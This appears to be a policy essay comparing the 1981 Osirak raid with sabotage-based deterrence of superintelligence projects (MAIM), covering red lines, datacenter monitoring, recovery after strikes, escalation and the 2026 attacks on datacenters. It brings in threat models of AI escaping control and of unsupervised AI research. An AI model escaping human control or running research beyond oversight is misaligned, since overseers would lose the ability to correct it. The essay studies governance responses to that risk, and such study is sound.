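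Hendrycks and colleagues draw their precedents from the nuclear age. After the Second World War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had a bomb. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in the 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. These cases show that governments and serious thinkers have found preventive action tempting, but no announced threat of sabotage persuaded a state to stop in any of them.

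The paper also denies advocating attacks. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes the claim that states will behave as MAIM predicts from the claim that the world would be safer if they did. Hendrycks and colleagues make both claims. They are not urging any government to attack, but they want the threat of attack to be stable and believable, which takes preparation. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that a supporter of MAIM might want datacenters to be in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and their security to be weak enough for rivals to see what was going on. Such a supporter might also want governments to have war plans ready for halting a rival's project.

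Delaney divides the prediction into three steps, using China as the state that feels threatened and the United States as the leader in AI:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 percent likely).
- China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The second step requires real attacks, so this figure is not an estimate of the chance that threats alone would work.

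Delaney believes the first step, which supplies the motive, mainly because AI may soon automate AI research, and a small lead could then grow quickly into overwhelming military superiority. The main reason to doubt it is that even a superintelligence might fail to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and a few dozen surviving warheads could still protect China. Begin also had to decide whether nuclear weapons were enough protection, and he chose not to rely on Israel's.

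Whether MAIM is desirable depends on what would happen without it. Delaney compares a MAIM crisis that turns into nuclear war, a slowdown negotiated under threat of sabotage, and an uninterrupted American race to superintelligence. People who think a rushed superintelligence would almost certainly escape control should accept some risk of war to get the slowdown, while those who think controlling it is a manageable technical problem, or that nuclear war would be catastrophic for the long-term future, may prefer the race.

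*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, describes how threats of sabotage could stall AI progress "without any international cooperation". MAIM differs most sharply from Yudkowsky's proposal in this respect, because it would use competition between nations to hold them all back, while he wanted governments to stop treating AI as a competition.

### A threat compared with a surprise raid

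Israel needed surprise in 1981, because a warning would have given Iraq time to prepare its air defences. A deterrent threat, by contrast, works only if the rival has some idea of what would provoke an attack, believes that the attack would follow, and trusts that holding back would keep it safe. Israel offered Iraq no such bargain. It put its demands mainly to France, and bombed the reactor when France refused.

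MAIM relies on a deterrent threat, which succeeds when no attack takes place. The dispute over the effects of the Osirak raid is therefore mostly relevant to what would happen if MAIM failed. A state that had to carry out its threat would, like Israel, be unsure whether it had delayed its rival or driven the work into hiding.

The Begin doctrine is a closer precedent than the raid for both MAIM and Yudkowsky's coalition, because it was a standing public threat. It did not stop Syria from building a reactor at al-Kibar. It may have discouraged other governments, but they would have left no reactor to find. The doctrine differs from MAIM in that the neighbours Israel threatened had little hope of successfully attacking its own nuclear sites, whereas under MAIM each of the main rivals could sabotage the others.

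## Where a datacenter resembles a reactor, and where it does not

Osirak's usefulness as a guide to attacks on AI projects depends mainly on whether the attacker knows what to hit, how much of the project survives, whether the survivors then work harder, and how the victim can retaliate.

### Knowing what to hit

Israel knew where Osirak was, and inspectors and French technicians had access to the site. Even so, the highest estimate of the reactor's plutonium output was 25 times the lowest, and Israeli estimates of how soon Iraq could have enough for a weapon ranged from one year to ten.

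A large datacenter is at least as easy to find as a reactor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that most datacenters sit above ground, cannot move and are hard to conceal. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), adds that the largest ones give off so much heat that builders cannot easily put them underground.

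It is much harder to see what a datacenter is doing. The same chips can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that they can make a finished model considerably more capable with further training and better tools. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this from a distance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on such observation, and that the MAIM proposal underestimates the difficulty.

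A deterrent threat also needs a red line, an act that would trigger the attack. The MAIM paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposes an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no human involvement. Hendrycks expects this to take months and thinks rivals would notice it in time to interfere. David Abecassis of MIRI replies that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that there may be no clear moment to react to, because AI will take over research gradually. He thinks a recursion might be over within days or weeks, whereas even Begin's worst case gave Israel a year. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections run from months to years.

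Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. But everyone would know if the grid went down, while AI research may become fully automatic gradually.

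MAIM's proponents want to reduce this uncertainty through transparency. Among other measures, they propose verifying where AI chips are, inspecting datacenters with the help of AI, and holding regular talks about which projects each side would find intolerable. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand these measures. MIRI calls this circular, since a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot see, and it could see them only once the threat had worked. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could escape this circle gradually, by starting with espionage and ambiguous threats and working towards formal verification.

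Inspections may not be enough to reassure a frightened government. At Osirak, inspectors had physical fuel to account for, and the IAEA was satisfied with what it found. Begin ordered the strike anyway because he feared what Iraq would do later. Inspectors at a datacenter could count chips, but they would struggle to predict what a model might soon be able to do.

MIRI would therefore draw the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of many chips in one place. Outsiders could monitor that more easily, but the line would also block a lot of harmless and useful AI work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that under any such arrangement, rivals must detect and stop a forbidden project within its breakout time, which is how long a country needs to secretly exceed the permitted level. Countries could lengthen that time by dismantling datacenters and chip factories,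 much as arms-control treaties have required states to destroy weapons.

### What survives a strike

Iraq could not build a replacement for Osirak by itself, and France withdrew. The scientists' knowledge survived the raid, as did the 12 kg of highly enriched fuel. Much more of an AI project might survive. A trained model is a file, and developers can keep copies of it elsewhere. They also save copies during training, so they could restart from the last good one if a strike destroyed the datacenter or sabotage corrupted the run. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that developers could move the training to another facility.

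Rivals can copy the file too. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and so stay competitive without an attack. Israel had no comparable option in 1981, because copying Osirak would not have made it safer.

The chips are the part of an AI project most like the reactor. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a powerful state could cut a rival off from advanced AI hardware for months or even years because the supply chain is fragile. A country that lost its chips might depend on foreign suppliers to replace them, as Iraq depended on France.

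Better algorithms can partly make up for lost chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that AI algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so the same result takes about a sixth of the computation a year later. A project's effective computing power is its number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If a strike leaves a project with a sixth of its chips and the project keeps pace with the trend, its effective computing power returns to its earlier level after one year. More generally, if a fraction *s* of the chips survives, recovery takes ln(1/*s*) / ln 6 years, which is less than five months if half the chips survive and about 15 months if a tenth do.

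This only returns the project to its level before the strike. Without the strike, it would have been at least six times further ahead by then, so the attacker has still gained about a year. The project might also fail to keep pace, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do, but he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A project with few chips left would recover faster if it could use methods that others had published or steal unpublished ones.

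Kaplan also reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and that public estimates have typically been too high. This makes an attacker's task harder, because fewer surviving chips than outsiders have assumed may be enough to train a leading model.

MIRI concludes that sabotage would probably delay a rival without stopping it. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never halted it. Abecassis calls this a limited sample, and a game can only reflect its designers' and players' assumptions about how well sabotage works. Stuxnet is better evidence, and it probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware would be harder to sabotage widely because it is spread among operators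 who use different machines.

If a strike only delays an AI program, the threat of one may not deter much. MIRI argues that a government hoping for permanent dominance would accept the delay, so its rivals would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would be far more dangerous. In a passage of *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose program is destroyed, so a threatened state might as well continue.

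Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. A rival that raced anyway would have to spend money protecting its datacenters, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These would be real gains, but most come from hindering a rival that the threat has failed to deter.

### Whether the builder tries harder

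After the raid on Osirak, Saddam Hussein turned a loose ambition into an organised weapons program. If a government reacted similarly to a strike on its AI project, the strike could bring the project's goal closer. Suppose a project is two years from its goal when a strike destroys 18 months' worth of work, leaving 42 months of work at the old pace. If the government responds by doubling that pace, the project finishes in 21 months, three months sooner than it would have without the strike.

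These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how an AI project would respond. The strike delays the project only if the new pace is less than 1.75 times the old one (42 ÷ 24). The result also depends on how quickly the extra effort begins. If it takes six months to organise that effort before the pace doubles, the project finishes after exactly two years, the same as without the strike.

Iraq could multiply its nuclear effort because it had hardly started. The leading AI companies already spend enormous sums, and it would be difficult to double the pace of one that had just lost much of its hardware. A government could do this most easily by taking chips that other companies were using for other purposes and giving them to the bombed project. It might do so if the attack convinced it that AI was a matter of national survival.

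An attack could also deter private investors. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that insurance for datacenters now costs much more and that some clients are reconsidering their projects. Iraq's program never depended on private investors, so its history is a poor guide to this effect. If investors left and the government did not replace their money, the strike would delay the project longer than the loss of the buildings alone would.

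Speeding up could also make the project more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country racing to build highly capable AI gives up some safety for speed. An Iraqi bomb would have been about as dangerous to Israel whether Iraq built it in a hurry or not. But if the attacker fears that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence, a strike that makes the builders hurry and stop sharing information could increase that danger. Yudkowsky could reply that his coalition would keep bombing as long as anyone kept building, which would prevent a rushed second attempt, but only if the coalition could find it.

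### A rival that can hit back

Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate in 1981. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and either could do the other enormous harm.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threats against a nuclear-armed rival would be credible. The US government's 2018 review of its nuclear policy said the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would therefore risk nuclear war even if it used only malware against an American AI project, and the risk would be larger if it used missiles. Its leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Before attacking, they would also have to be very confident that a superintelligence was coming and that it would leave them helpless. Most of the world currently regards training AI as normal business and would regard firing missiles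 at datacenters as outrageous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attitudes will change once governments understand what is at stake. They argue that a superintelligence might let its owner disable everyone else's nuclear weapons, so trying to build one is the real aggression and sabotage is proportionate self-defence. They note that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. Begin made much the same self-defence argument about Osirak, and although the Security Council rejected it, he believed it enough to attack. Deterrence depends less on whether such an argument is right than on whether the state being deterred thinks its rival believes it.

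MAIM's ladder of escalation is supposed to limit risk by having states begin with small, covert acts. Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, because the developer still expects the project to fail. But they also want sabotage to communicate rising discomfort and show that worse may follow, which an anonymous act does poorly. The Iraqis carried on despite the anonymous sabotage of 1979 and 1980.

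The two sides also disagree about what to compare MAIM with. Some critics point out that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, but say any race to superintelligence would create the same danger, and MAIM would at least add warnings and agreed limits. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could instead protect its datacenters, hide its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They say this is risky but "isn't obviously riskier" than a badly coordinated version of MAIM.

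Other researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, would rather make attacks pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, modelled on measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends combining resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience would conflict with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable.

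### The attacks of 2026

Iran's drone attacks on Amazon datacenters in March 2026 caused fires and power cuts at two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A third site, in Bahrain, was also damaged, possibly by a drone that struck nearby. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, people in the UAE could not use many banking and food-delivery apps, and the disruption lasted at least eleven days.

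Iran attacked an Amazon datacenter in Bahrain again on 21 July, saying that Amazon supported US military intelligence. By early August, CNN had counted at least five datacenters in the region that Iran or the United States had attacked, including one in Iran. In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the damaged sites, but most customers had recovered from backups or copies elsewhere. An AI developer with copies of its model in several places could expect to recover the same way.

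In October, Ukrainian drones hit three datacenters belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian datacenters. The attack disrupted email, payments and navigation for Russians. The Council on Foreign Relations expects it to set back Russian AI, because the sites held supercomputers built with American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. This supports the view that chips are the hardest thing to recover, but the forecast came within days of the attack and concerns a country that was already years behind in AI and short of advanced chips. None of the strikes was aimed at stopping a rival from building superintelligence, and none has yet shown how long an attack would delay a leading AI developer.

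Whether the March attacks were lawful depends on facts that are not public. Just Security explains that a datacenter is a lawful target in wartime if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Amazon's contracts with the US military are not enough, because the armed forces must be using the particular building or be almost certain to use it later. When in doubt, the attacker should presume that the building is civilian. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify the role" of the datacenters in supporting the enemy, but Iran should have established that role before it attacked.

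Many datacenters serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a target, so an attacker need not weigh the damage to the civilian servers inside, while the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must. Just Security does not conclude whether the attacks were lawful, because nobody outside the governments and companies involved knows what the buildings were used for.

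Its analysis also leaves aside whether Iran had any right to use force against the UAE and Bahrain. That would be the main question for a peacetime strike on an AI project, and the Security Council ruled against Israel on it in 1981. Even during a war, the possibility that a civilian training run might one day produce a dangerous AI would probably be too speculative to make the datacenter a military target.

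In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed its location on a map. Stargate UAE is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which was originally meant to occupy a single site of ten square miles. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, says that the UAE will now probably spread most of the campus across the country. It says officials are also considering air defences and underground buildings, and might put the facilities with the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the details.

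The redesign would test Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the largest datacenters cannot easily be built underground, and that protecting them would take time a developer could not spare. Reuters could not find out how much the changes would raise the cost or delay the work. If the changes are affordable, other countries may copy them, and a state later trying to stop an AI project would have to find more sites and get through better defences than Israel did in 1981. In *Data Centers at War*, Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) point out that peacetime decisions about where to put datacenters and how to protect them may also determine how much danger civilians face in a war.
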